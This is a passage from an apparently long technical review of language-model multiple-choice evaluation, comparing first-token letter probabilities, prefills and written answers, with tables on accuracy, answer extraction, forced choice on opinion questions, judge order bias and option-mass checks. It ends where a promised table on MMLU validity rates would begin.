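MMLU has correct answers, so there they could compare accuracy as well. These results, in per cent, come from an instruction to give only a single letter:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
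| Llama-2-13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

The written answers scored higher for every model, but the lead was large only for the two models with the most mismatches.

### Changes to the question

In April 2024, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, asked whether written answers also hold steadier when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They added typos to MMLU questions, swapped letters or words, and reordered the options. They then measured how much a model's answers to the same question varied, using entropy:

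$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(A_i)\log_2 P(A_i)$$

Here $P(A_i)$ is the share of runs that gave answer $A_i$, and $m$ is the number of different answers. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and a model that splits its answers evenly between two options has an entropy of 1.

| Model | Typos, first token | Typos, written answer | Reordered options, first token | Reordered options, written answer |
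|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Written answers were clearly steadier than first-token answers for three of the models. The choice between them made almost no difference for Mistral-7B, whose first token usually matched its written answer.

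Some of that steadiness comes from refusals, because a model that refuses a question every time also has an entropy of 0. Llama-2-7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's Moral Scenarios subject. Its score there for bias towards particular letters was 0 because it never picked a letter. Refusals can't explain the result for Gemma-7B, though, because it rarely answered outside the given options.

Gemma-7B usually opened its replies with "Answer:" and then gave a letter, so Wang and colleagues also tried reading the probabilities at the third token, after the model had in effect written its own prefill. The results were only slightly more robust, and still less robust than the written answers. This is weak evidence against prefilling, because the third token is the wrong place to read the answer whenever a reply opens differently.

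Both papers tested models that few evaluators would choose today, and neither used a prefill. Later work has found a smaller gap in accuracy. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their probability method placed "Answer:" after the marker that opens the reply, which is a short prefill. They compared it with written answers extracted by xFinder, a family of models trained for that task. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, average accuracy was 58.3 per cent with the prefill and 59.7 per cent with written answers. Written answers also led by 1.2 points on OpenBookQA and 1.6 on ARC-Challenge. For Llama-2-7B, they led by 1.7 points on MMLU-Redux, whereas the February study had found a lead of 6.1 on MMLU without a prefill. The questions and prompts differ between the two studies, but the gap is smaller with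 a prefill, as supporters of prefilling would expect.

### Extracting an answer can fail too

Wang and colleagues had already found that programs for extracting the choice from a reply vary widely in accuracy. On their annotated replies to opinion questions, searching for a letter followed by a full stop identified the choice correctly only 55 per cent of the time, while a model trained on 1,000 examples did so 99 per cent of the time.

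Molfese and colleagues had people read 1,000 replies to MMLU-Redux questions and compared their readings with those of automatic methods. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

They multiply it by 100, so that 100 means perfect agreement.

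| Method | Free reply | Reasoning requested | Answer format specified | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Llama (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Qwen (500 million parameters) | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| "Answer:" prefill, letter probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Human readers with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

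The text patterns found no answer in 5.5 per cent of free replies and 8.2 per cent of replies with reasoning. When the prompt specified the answer format, they missed only 0.6 per cent. Such misses can distort a score. On OpenBookQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.0 per cent with the text patterns and 85.2 per cent with xFinder.

xFinder's weakness is that it finds answers where there are none. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one option but whose conclusion named another, and 1,000 that argued for several options. The extractor should have marked all of them as invalid. xFinder-Llama did so for 1.9 per cent of the first kind and 10.9 per cent of the second, and xFinder-Qwen for less than 1 per cent of either.

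In another test, the reply only listed the options and said that one of them was correct. The extractor, xFinder-Llama, still picked an option for 58.9 per cent of the MMLU-Redux questions, and 68.2 per cent of its picks were right. It was evidently answering the questions itself. A model under test could therefore get credit for the extractor's knowledge, at least when the model's replies are vague.

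However, few replies are so vague or contradictory that readers can't find an answer. The human readers found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 replies. Of these, 23 contradicted themselves, 15 ran out of space, 12 were irrelevant, six were refusals, and two attached the wrong letter to an option.

### Prefilled scores against classified replies

Supporters of prefilling can reply that a prefill gives about the same score as free generation and avoids generating and classifying whole replies. Cappelletti and colleagues tested this with their eight models. Each model received the question and options and replied freely. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or xFinder-Qwen then assigned the reply to an option.

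With Llama-3.1-70B as the classifier, written answers scored about the same as prefilled ones on most benchmarks, including the tests of knowledge and commonsense. Prefilled answers scored noticeably lower on MathQA and ARC-Challenge, which demand more reasoning. With xFinder instead, prefilled answers scored higher in most cases, with rough ties on OpenBookQA and Moral Stories and mixed results on MathQA. They also often scored higher than written answers classified by GPT-3.5-Turbo on OpenBookQA, Social IQa and SciQ, the three benchmarks in the main comparison.

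Those wins are awkward, because Cappelletti and colleagues call free generation their gold standard and wanted to see how closely a prefill approximates it. A perfect stand-in would have the same score as the standard. If the prefill scores higher, there must be questions where the prefilled letter is right and the letter recorded for the written reply is wrong. The classifier may have misread a correct reply, which would make the prefill the more faithful record of what the model wrote. Or the model may have written a wrong answer, so that the prefill overstates what a user would get. Accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

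If the prefill ties with the written replies when Llama-3.1-70B classifies them but wins when xFinder does, at least part of the win must come from how the replies are classified. xFinder may also have been at a disadvantage, because it normally receives the question along with the options and the reply, but the prompt that Cappelletti and colleagues print leaves the question out. The Llama classifier could overstate the accuracy of the written replies by using its own knowledge to fill in vague ones. Human readers could settle the matter by checking a sample of the questions on which the methods disagree.

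This comparison also can't measure refusals, because the classifier's prompt required it to choose "one and only one" of the options, even when the model had refused to answer.

### Equal scores can hide different answers

Even a tie would not show that the two methods pick the same option on each question. Let $p$ be the accuracy with a prefill, $w$ the accuracy of the written answers, and $d$ the share of questions on which the two choices differ. Two correct answers to the same question must agree, which gives

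$$|p - w| \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(1,\; 2 - p - w)$$

If both methods score 98 per cent, they can differ on at most 4 per cent of the questions. A tie on SciQ, where several models score about that well, therefore shows that the methods agree on nearly all the questions. If both score 60 per cent, they could differ on up to 80 per cent. In the February 2024 results for MMLU, Mixtral's two accuracies were 0.4 points apart, but its answers differed on 9.0 per cent of the questions.

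The human readings by Molfese and colleagues provide the same kind of evidence for an actual prefill. On free replies, the prefilled letter and the human reading agreed with a kappa of only 74.7 out of 100. If the choices are spread evenly over four letters, chance agreement is 0.25 and observed agreement is about 0.25 + 0.747 × 0.75 = 0.81. So the prefilled letter differed from the human reading on roughly 19 replies in 100, although the average accuracies on the whole benchmark were only 1.4 points apart. In about six of those 19, the readers found no valid answer, so a method that always returns a letter could not have matched them. In the rest, the prefill returned a different letter from the one the model chose in its written reply.

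Agreement was much higher when the prompt also told the model to answer in the form "Answer: [label]", a combination of instruction and prefill that the eight-model comparison did not test. Kappa rose to 94.1, or about 96 per cent observed agreement on the same assumption. But the instruction also shortened the model's written answers, and their accuracy fell from 59.7 to 58.0 per cent. The methods agreed partly because the written reply had become more like the prefilled one.

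Such differences may not matter much when ranking models by average knowledge, but they matter to anyone who wants to know which questions a model gets wrong.

### Declining to answer and guessing when forced

Suppose a model would decline 20 per cent of four-option questions and answer three quarters of the others correctly. A prefill makes it choose every time. If it can only guess on the questions it would have declined, it gets one in four of them right on average. This adds 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 percentage points, to its measured accuracy, which rises from 60 to 65 per cent.

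| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written replies | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Forced letter | 65% | 35% | 0% |

Forcing an answer letter can raise a model's score without adding to what the model knows. If the model would otherwise decline a share $r$ of questions with $k$ options each, blind guessing on them adds $r/k$ to the score on average. This happens because ordinary accuracy gives a wrong answer the same zero as a declined one.

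Deducting points for errors removes the reward for guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ and declining scores 0, an answer with a probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of $q - (1-q)c$, which is positive only if $q > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of one third of a point, the threshold is 25 per cent, so a blind guess among four options gains nothing on average. In the example, both rows of the table then come to 53.3 points out of 100. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes a stricter version among its prompts, with a penalty of 3 points and a threshold of 75 per cent.

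A model can respond to such a rule only if it can decline to answer, so a test that uses a prefill must include abstention among the permitted labels. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) includes an ABSTAIN response, removes the correct option, and counts how often a model still picks a wrong one.

How much forced guessing adds to accuracy depends on the model and the test. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gave models an extra "Unknown" option. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it for 1.4 per cent of MMLU questions and 42.4 per cent of questions in the logic benchmark FLD. Blind guessing among four options on those MMLU questions would add only about a third of a percentage point to its score. Many models rarely decline to answer, even when they should. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested eleven models on questions with the correct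 option deleted, with an instruction that allowed them to answer "none". The rate at which they picked a wrong option ranged from 12.0 to 97.5 per cent. A prefill would presumably change little for the models with the highest rates.

Forced answers are not always blind guesses. According to the study of the "Unknown" option, merely adding an extra option can trigger abstention. Llama-2-7B refused the Moral Scenarios questions because of its safety training, so the refusals don't show whether it knew the answers. An evaluator could check by scoring the declined questions separately. With four options, prefilled accuracy near 25 per cent on those questions would suggest guessing. Much higher accuracy would suggest that the model knew some of the answers, although a user reading its written replies would still not have received them.

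Reading a model's replies to multiple-choice questions may not show how often it would refuse in realistic use either. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that two models almost never refused multiple-choice versions of questions they usually refused in open form, and identified the answer-format instruction as the cause.

### Forced choices on opinions and values

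A forced answer to a knowledge question can be correct, but opinion questions have no correct option, so the choice itself is the result. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined forced answers to opinion questions in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

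The researchers first gave ten models the propositions and options without requiring a choice. Zephyr-7B and three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and even the most compliant model, Mistral-7B v0.1, picked one for only 75.8 per cent of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, 63 per cent argued for both sides and only 6 per cent were refusals. Most of these replies contained a position of sorts, but the test had no label for it. When the prompt required a choice, Mistral-7B v0.1 picked an option every time, so those results alone would suggest that it had a complete set of political opinions.

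Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B v0.1 to write about the same propositions, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 reversed its majority position on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral-7B on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. The open prompts still asked for a clear stance, so the reversals came from the change of format and setting rather than from the freedom to stay neutral. Across ten wordings of the open prompt, GPT-3.5 still contradicted itself on 13 propositions and Mistral-7B on ten, compared with 23 and 14 in the multiple-choice format.

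Some researchers have since changed their methods. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites this criticism, lets models answer survey questions freely, and then maps the replies to the survey's scale. Evidence on how forced choice affects measured values is still mixed, according to the review of earlier studies in *GYROval* (2026). One of those studies found that forced choices looked nearly random after correction for option order and labels, while another found that models were fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions.

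Röttger and colleagues forced choices with instructions, whereas Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, used the prefill "My answer is" on a related task. They had ten open models predict the political answers of real survey respondents in the United States and Germany from descriptions of each person. They then changed the order and labelling of the options and measured how well the predictions agreed, using a version of kappa in which 1 is perfect agreement.

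| Method | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bare first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| "My answer is" prefill | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Free reply, then classification | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Forced choice in a fixed template | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The prefill barely improved on the bare first token, and free replies were far more consistent. In the last row, the software made the model fill in a short template with one of the listed options, which leaves it no more room to hedge or refuse than a prefill does. The results were still almost as consistent as with free replies, and the predictions were slightly more accurate on three of the four surveys. Forcing a choice therefore did not by itself make the answers unstable on this task, which complicates the case for free text. Predicting what a described person would say is different from giving an opinion or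 answering a science question, so these figures may not apply to those tasks.

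## The case for checking whether the model was about to answer at all

A restricted first-token score always returns a label, even when the model was about to write "The", refuse, or answer a different question. Some researchers complain that the score looks the same whether or not it measured the right thing, so they want evaluators to check what the model was about to do before using the score. They don't object to prefilling, and some recommend it.

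### Failing to answer and answering wrongly

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, separate two kinds of error that a restricted score mixes together. Write $z(t)$ for the logit of token $t$ at the scored position, $\mathcal{A}$ for the permitted answers and $y$ for the correct one. They define two margins:

$$\text{gate gap} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} z(a) - \max_{t \notin \mathcal{A}} z(t), \qquad \text{value gap} = z(y) - \max_{a \in \mathcal{A},\, a \neq y} z(a)$$

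A negative gate gap means first-token misalignment, which Karim and colleagues call a gating error. If the gate gap is positive but the value gap is negative, the model answers wrongly, and they call this a binding error. A restricted score depends only on the value gap, so it cannot reveal gating errors.

A prefill should mainly help with gating. In Karim and colleagues' own experiments, small models had to recall a value from earlier in a long prompt. The prompts ended with an unfinished line, "KEY1 = [", which works much like a prefill. The models usually supplied a value of the right kind, but often the wrong one. Binding errors made up 65 to 100 per cent of the mistakes on one of the two tasks.

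### A forecast that began as an exam answer

Guo and colleagues found a test in which gating failed almost completely while the scores looked normal. In this test, a forecasting model sees a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on the passage. It predicts how many of 100 readers who see the note but not the passage would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. The prompt quotes the readers' question in full, including its last line, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." The instruction to give a forecast comes after that.

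In one example, the note describes a Japanese woman's trip to the United States and gives A as the correct answer. Qwen3-4B gave the token "A" a probability that rounds to 1. The five permitted numbers had an option mass of $5.36 \times 10^{-12}$, or about one in 190 billion. When Guo and colleagues let the model continue, it wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line, so it answered the reader's question before making the forecast.

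A scorer limited to the five numbers gives no hint of this. It takes a weighted average of the numbers:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_{o \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{o}{100}\, P(o \mid c)}{\sum_{o \in \mathcal{A}} P(o \mid c)}$$

The division removes the scale, so an option mass of $10^{-12}$ yields as ordinary a forecast as one of 0.99.

In another 60 prompts, the notes were about an unrelated passage and gave no answer. An answer letter was still the most probable token in 58 of them, so the model was not just copying the "A" from the note.

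### Option mass on nine models

Guo and colleagues then used one fixed note with 64 questions and measured option mass on nine models, with and without the prefill "Out of 100 such readers, about ". The last column of the table gives the share of questions for which the most probable token without the prefill was an answer to the quoted question.

| Model | Median option mass, no prefill | Median option mass, prefill | Answer letter first, no prefill |
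|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | $2.7 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.9994 | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | $8.1 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.9995 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1.0000 | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0038 | 0.9993 | 55% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.0006 | 0.9334 | 98% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.9905 | 47% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.0001 | 0.5321 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.3895 | 0.8883 | 72% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0003 | 0.9935 | 0% |

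The medians without a prefill are low for different reasons. Llama-3-8B mostly opened with remarks such as "A clever question!", while the chat templates for Mistral and Falcon also leave out a space. Phi-3-mini's five numbers all began with the same token before the prefill was added, so its median without one is not usable.

Option mass can be low on some questions even when the median is above 0.5. With the prefill, Mistral's option mass stayed below 0.5 on seven of the 64 questions and was 0.002 on the lowest. Falcon's most probable number never had a probability above 0.32.

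### Which instruction the models followed

To find the cause, Guo and colleagues deleted the quoted line that asks for a letter and changed nothing else. The share of questions with an answer letter as the most probable token fell to zero on Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, and to 1.6 per cent on SmolLM2 and Mistral. On Phi-3-mini it fell from 98 to 50 per cent, and reached zero only when they also deleted the list of options. Deleting the list alone had a much smaller effect, with a letter still the most probable token on 67 to 89 per cent of questions for the three Qwen3 models and SmolLM2.

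They also replaced the line with other instructions, such as one to translate the passage into French. Six of the seven models then began translating in 22 to 97 per cent of replies, so they were often following an instruction meant for someone else. These percentages come from an AI judge whose labels agreed closely with human ones.

Telling a model not to answer the quoted question is less reliable than prefilling its reply. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B this instruction and put markers around the question, but the option mass stayed below 0.5 on 43 of the 64 questions, compared with two for the prefill.

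Rewriting the whole prompt worked better. A language model that had not been told about the failure wrote two new versions, both stating that the letter instruction was for the readers. With either version, all eight models put an answer letter first on fewer than half of the questions. The original failure therefore depends heavily on one prompt, and a careful prompt writer might never have encountered it. Still, each new version left three models with a median option mass below 0.5, for other reasons such as the missing space.

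### Whether the repaired forecast predicts anything

High option mass shows that the model is about to write a permitted number, but that number could still be a worthless forecast. Guo and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts with what readers did. Each model wrote its own notes on 240 passages, answered the questions from the notes alone, and forecast whether its answers would be right.

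Their main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. For $n_+$ successes and $n_-$ failures,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,\text{success}}\;\sum_{j:\,\text{failure}}\left(\mathbf{1}[\hat{p}_i > \hat{p}_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[\hat{p}_i = \hat{p}_j]\right)$$

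Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

The prefill raised the average AUC across Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B from 0.4929, which is indistinguishable from guessing, to 0.6152, a gain of 0.1223 (95 per cent interval 0.0449 to 0.1993). For Qwen3-14B alone, the interval for the gain includes zero. Llama-3-8B rose from 0.5231 to 0.6044 with the prefill. Both conditions used the same permitted numbers and formula, so the gain came from moving the scored position.

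An AUC of 0.62 is modest, and AUC measures only how well the forecasts rank correct answers above wrong ones. The Brier score, which here compares each forecast with the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), also reflects whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

| Forecast | Qwen3 average, Brier | Llama-3-8B, Brier |
|---|---|---|
| No prefill | 0.4749 | 0.2640 |
| Prefill | 0.2544 | 0.2522 |
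| Always 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Always the reader's actual success rate | 0.2150 | 0.2431 |

The prefill removed most of the excess error in the Qwen3 forecasts, but **forecasting 0.5 every time would still have done better** than the Qwen3 average or Llama-3-8B. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B each beat the 0.5 forecast, by less than 0.004. No model beat a constant forecast equal to its reader's success rate, although this comparison favors the constant forecast because nobody knows that rate in advance.

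These results also complicate the case for reading what the model writes. Guo and colleagues let the models reply freely and took the first permitted number in the text. Across four models, the written numbers had an average AUC of 0.5356, 0.0772 below the prefilled forecasts. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of the 240 passages, so its written forecasts could hardly rank them. The prefilled score averages over five probabilities and can reflect small differences between passages, but a user would see only the "70".

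### Confidence scores with the same fault

P(True), a popular measure of a model's confidence, is the probability the model gives to "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true. Guo and colleagues examined the default version in lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating models' uncertainty. The prompt offers the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False", but the software measures the probability that the reply starts with the word "True". On MMLU, the prompt also quotes a question that includes an instruction to answer with a letter.

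Of 500 MMLU questions, the most probable token was an answer letter on 387 for Qwen3-4B, 496 for Qwen3-8B and all 500 for Qwen3-14B. The letter was often C or D, which aren't options in the true-or-false question. The next table gives the AUC for telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the three models. TriviaQA is a set of open-ended factual questions.

| What the scorer reads | MMLU | TriviaQA |
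|---|---|---|
| "True" at the start of the reply (library default) | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" against "False", same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "(A" against "(B", same position | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| "A" against "B" after the prefill "The possible answer is (" | 0.632 | 0.868 |
| Library default, quoted instruction deleted | 0.587 | 0.731 |

Prefilling the reply corrects the score, but dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" also corrects it, without a prefill. The difference between the two corrections is within the margin of error on both tests.

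A little algebra explains why the division helps. Let $M = P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})$ and $R = P(\text{True})/M$. Then

$$\log P(\text{True}) = \log M + \log R$$

$R$ reflects the model's preference for "True" over "False", while $M$ reflects how close the model came to writing either word. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B's $R$ had an AUC of 0.674. Its $M$ had an AUC of 0.353, so $M$ tended to be lower when the answer was right. The library's default combines $R$ and $M$ and had an AUC of 0.423, worse than guessing.

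The division recovered a useful ranking even though "True" and "False" together had a median probability of about $10^{-10}$ or less on MMLU. The forecasts also used a division, but without a prefill they ranked readers no better than chance. Low option mass is therefore a warning, and only a comparison with known outcomes can show whether the score is still usable. A prefill does not always help either. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, the AUC was 0.659 with the library's default and 0.597 with the prefill, although the interval for that difference just includes zero.

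An invalid reading can even make a method look good. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, had several image-and-text models answer each question and kept the answer with the highest confidence score. Of 34 ways to measure confidence, the probability of "True" at the first token won most often. But one of the models, GLM-4.6V, almost always opens with a formatting marker, so its score was close to zero regardless of the probability it later gave to "True". In six examples, the probability of "True" was 0.0 to 2.6 per cent at the first token and 18.2 to 99.7 per cent where the model wrote "True" or "False". The method did well because it kept discarding the answers of GLM-4.6V, a weaker model, and Smith and Ferrie call its lead "spurious".

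Reading the written reply doesn't always avoid the problem. OpenCompass, another evaluation program, by default uses an AI judge to mark MMLU answers "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The judge's prompt quotes the original question, whose options also have letters. Guo and colleagues ran this set-up with Llama-3-8B as the judge and reordered the options in 500 cases. The judge made 44 errors when the correct option had the same letter as the wrong verdict, and one when the correct option was C or D.

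### Undecided judges pick whatever comes first

AI judges often compare two responses, and a careful evaluator shows them each pair in both orders. If the judge's preferred response changes with the order, the verdict has "flipped". In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested how the flip rate depends on how the evaluator reads the verdict. They compared the two verdict labels at the first token, and separately let the judge write up to 500 tokens (1,500 if no verdict appeared) and extracted the verdict from the text. The judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and three sizes of Qwen3. The prompt asked for exactly one character.

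Villuri and colleagues pooled 924 undecided pairs from five set-ups. For each pair, the judge's most probable first token was not a verdict label in at least one of the two orders. When they forced a choice at the first token, 829 verdicts (89.7 per cent) flipped, compared with 439 (47.5 per cent) when the judge wrote its verdict.

With two labels, a flip means that the judge chose the same position both times. In 827 of the 829 flips, it chose the first position. The forced reading thus recorded very little besides a preference for whichever response came first. Written verdicts did not show that extreme preference, but they were still not good. A judge that tossed a coin each time would flip on half the pairs. The accuracy of both methods on these pairs was close to chance.

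The difference barely shows up in accuracy. The two methods' accuracies differed by less than one point in seven of Villuri and colleagues' ten set-ups, and by 6.7 points at most. This makes sense because a judge that always picks the first response is right in one of the two orders, so it scores 50 per cent, the same as a judge that guesses. An evaluator who wants an overall accuracy figure may lose little by forcing a choice, but one who wants to measure order effects will overstate them.

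The second column of the following table gives the share of pairs on which the judge was about to start its reply with a verdict in both orders. The last column uses the written verdict wherever the judge was not about to start with one. The last row is for the benchmark LLMBar, and all other rows are for JudgeBench.

| Judge and labels | Starts with a verdict | Flips, forced first token | Flips, written verdict where undecided |
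|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, X/Y | 99.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, X/Y | 97.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, X/Y | 66.3% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, X/Y, LLMBar | 100.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

Qwen3-8B's readiness to answer changed by 17 points when only the labels changed, and from 50.6 to 100 per cent when only the benchmark changed. Results differed even more between studies. Llama-3.1-8B started with a valid label on 99.8 per cent of pairs here, but on only 9.5 per cent of MMLU questions in Cappelletti and colleagues' plain set-up. Both the tasks and the prompts differed, so we can't tell which mattered more. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that a validity rate from another paper will apply to their own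 test.

The pooled result comes only from Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters, used in five set-ups. The other two judges were left out because they were undecided on only 19 pairs in total.

Villuri and colleagues mention prefilling as a plausible remedy but did not test it. It may not be enough, because a prefill would probably make nearly every first token a valid label, but the label might still depend on position. Llama-3.1-8B started with a verdict on almost every JudgeBench pair without a prefill, and it still flipped on 58.2 per cent of them. If a prefill made undecided judges behave the same way, the validity rate would be very high but the order effect would remain.

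### Order effects when the options are A to D

The same pattern appears in ordinary multiple-choice tests. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, read first-token answers from 41 models on 12 benchmarks. They rotated the options so that each one appeared once under every letter. A question whose chosen option never changes contributes equally to all the letters, so any unevenness must come from questions that flip. If $f$ is the share of all answers that each letter receives, and $g$ is the same share among questions that flip, then

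$$\text{SD}(f) = \text{flip rate} \times \text{SD}(g)$$

SD is the standard deviation across letters. The formula separates how often order changes an answer from how strongly the changing answers favour particular letters. For the 924 undecided pairs above, the flip rate is 0.897 and SD(g) is 0.498, close to its maximum of 0.5 for two labels. Their product is 0.446, so the first position received 94.6 per cent of the forced verdicts.

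Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models flip less, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips were also concentrated in questions where the two leading letters had similar probabilities. This fits the behaviour of undecided judges, since position can affect the choice more when a model only slightly favours one answer.

Dividing out a model's general preference for certain letters removed almost none of the flips. Multiplying each option's probability under one order by its probability under the reverse order removed about a third of them, but partly by making the model settle on the same wrong option.

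Surveys have no accuracy score that would limit such effects. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census survey. They read the letter probabilities after "Answer:" and rescaled them to sum to one. Every model leaned noticeably towards "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers became almost uniform. They point out that GPT-2 could seem to represent mostly women or mostly men, depending on the order of the two answers to the question about sex.

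### Six checks before using a score

Guo and colleagues recommend the following checks for any score that compares a fixed set of options:

1. Measure the option mass at the scored position. If the median is below 0.5, then on at least half the questions most of the probability lies outside the options.
2. Find the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. An answer letter where the evaluator wants a forecast suggests that the model is answering something else.
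3. Let the model continue from the scored position and read what it writes.
4. Confirm that the options begin with different tokens in the actual prompt.
5. Look at the last characters of the finished prompt, and test whether a space is missing.
6. Try a prefill, repeat the other checks with it in place, and compare the new score with the outcome that it should predict.

The first five steps don't require knowing the correct answers, and the first two need only one run of the model per question. Those two rarely disagree. Across 1,024 readings, Guo and colleagues found 13 in which an option was the most probable token but the option mass was below one half, or the reverse. Step 6 is more demanding, but it is the only one that tests whether the score means anything. The flip rates above suggest adding reordering the options as a seventh step.

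The checks require access to token probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) used a partial solution in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, a study of how seven models play two economic games. They could see only the five most probable tokens at each position, so they added up the probabilities of the valid answers among those five. They excluded any result with a total below 0.90 from analyses that needed the full distribution. This rule probably discards some sound results, because with up to 31 valid answers, a low total could also mean that the model had spread its probability over many of them.

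Option mass is not very informative about a judge that reasons before it gives a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to use token probabilities to find out whether such a judge had seriously considered a verdict of "conflicting". The judge's written reasoning had already determined the verdict before the judge stated it, so a tiny probability for the other labels did not show that the judge had never considered them.

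A valid first token can also differ from the reply's conclusion. Villuri and colleagues took 300 pairs per judge on which the judge started with a verdict, and compared that opening verdict with the one at the end of the reply. Among replies with a clear final verdict, the two differed in 5.5 per cent for Qwen3-4B, 5.4 per cent for Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B and none for Llama-3.1-8B. Typically the judge opened with "X", then gave reasons and concluded "Y".

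For evaluators who can accept errors of that size, Villuri and colleagues suggest using the first token when it is a valid verdict and having the judge write a reply only when it isn't. In their tests, this avoided 85.5 per cent of the written replies.

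## Whether more valid answers means more correct answers

A prefill usually makes the first token a valid label more often. Supporters of prefilling, such as Cappelletti and colleagues, regard the newly valid letters as answers that the first token missed without the prefill. Critics reply that a valid letter can still be wrong. The published scores are detailed enough to show how much of the gain comes from validity alone.

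### Splitting full-vocabulary accuracy into two factors

Let $F$ be full-vocabulary accuracy, $v$ the validity rate and $a$ the accuracy among valid answers. If $n_v$ of the $n$ questions get a valid answer and $n_c$ of those answers are correct, then

$$F = \frac{n_c}{n} = \frac{n_v}{n}\times\frac{n_c}{n_v} = v \times a$$

Dividing $F$ by $v$ therefore gives $a$, the accuracy among valid answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, this is 6.4 / 9.5, or about 67 per cent, without the prefill and 64.0 / 99.3, or about 64 per cent, with it. Full-vocabulary accuracy rose tenfold even though valid answers were slightly less likely to be correct. If $a$ had stayed the same, the higher validity rate would have added 60.5 points, but the fall in $a$ reduced the gain by 2.9 points, to 57.6.

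The next table repeats the calculation for all eight models on MMLU, in per cent. The last column estimates how often the newly valid answers were right, by dividing the increase in $F$ by the increase in $v$. This assumes that questions with a valid answer before the prefill kept the same answer.

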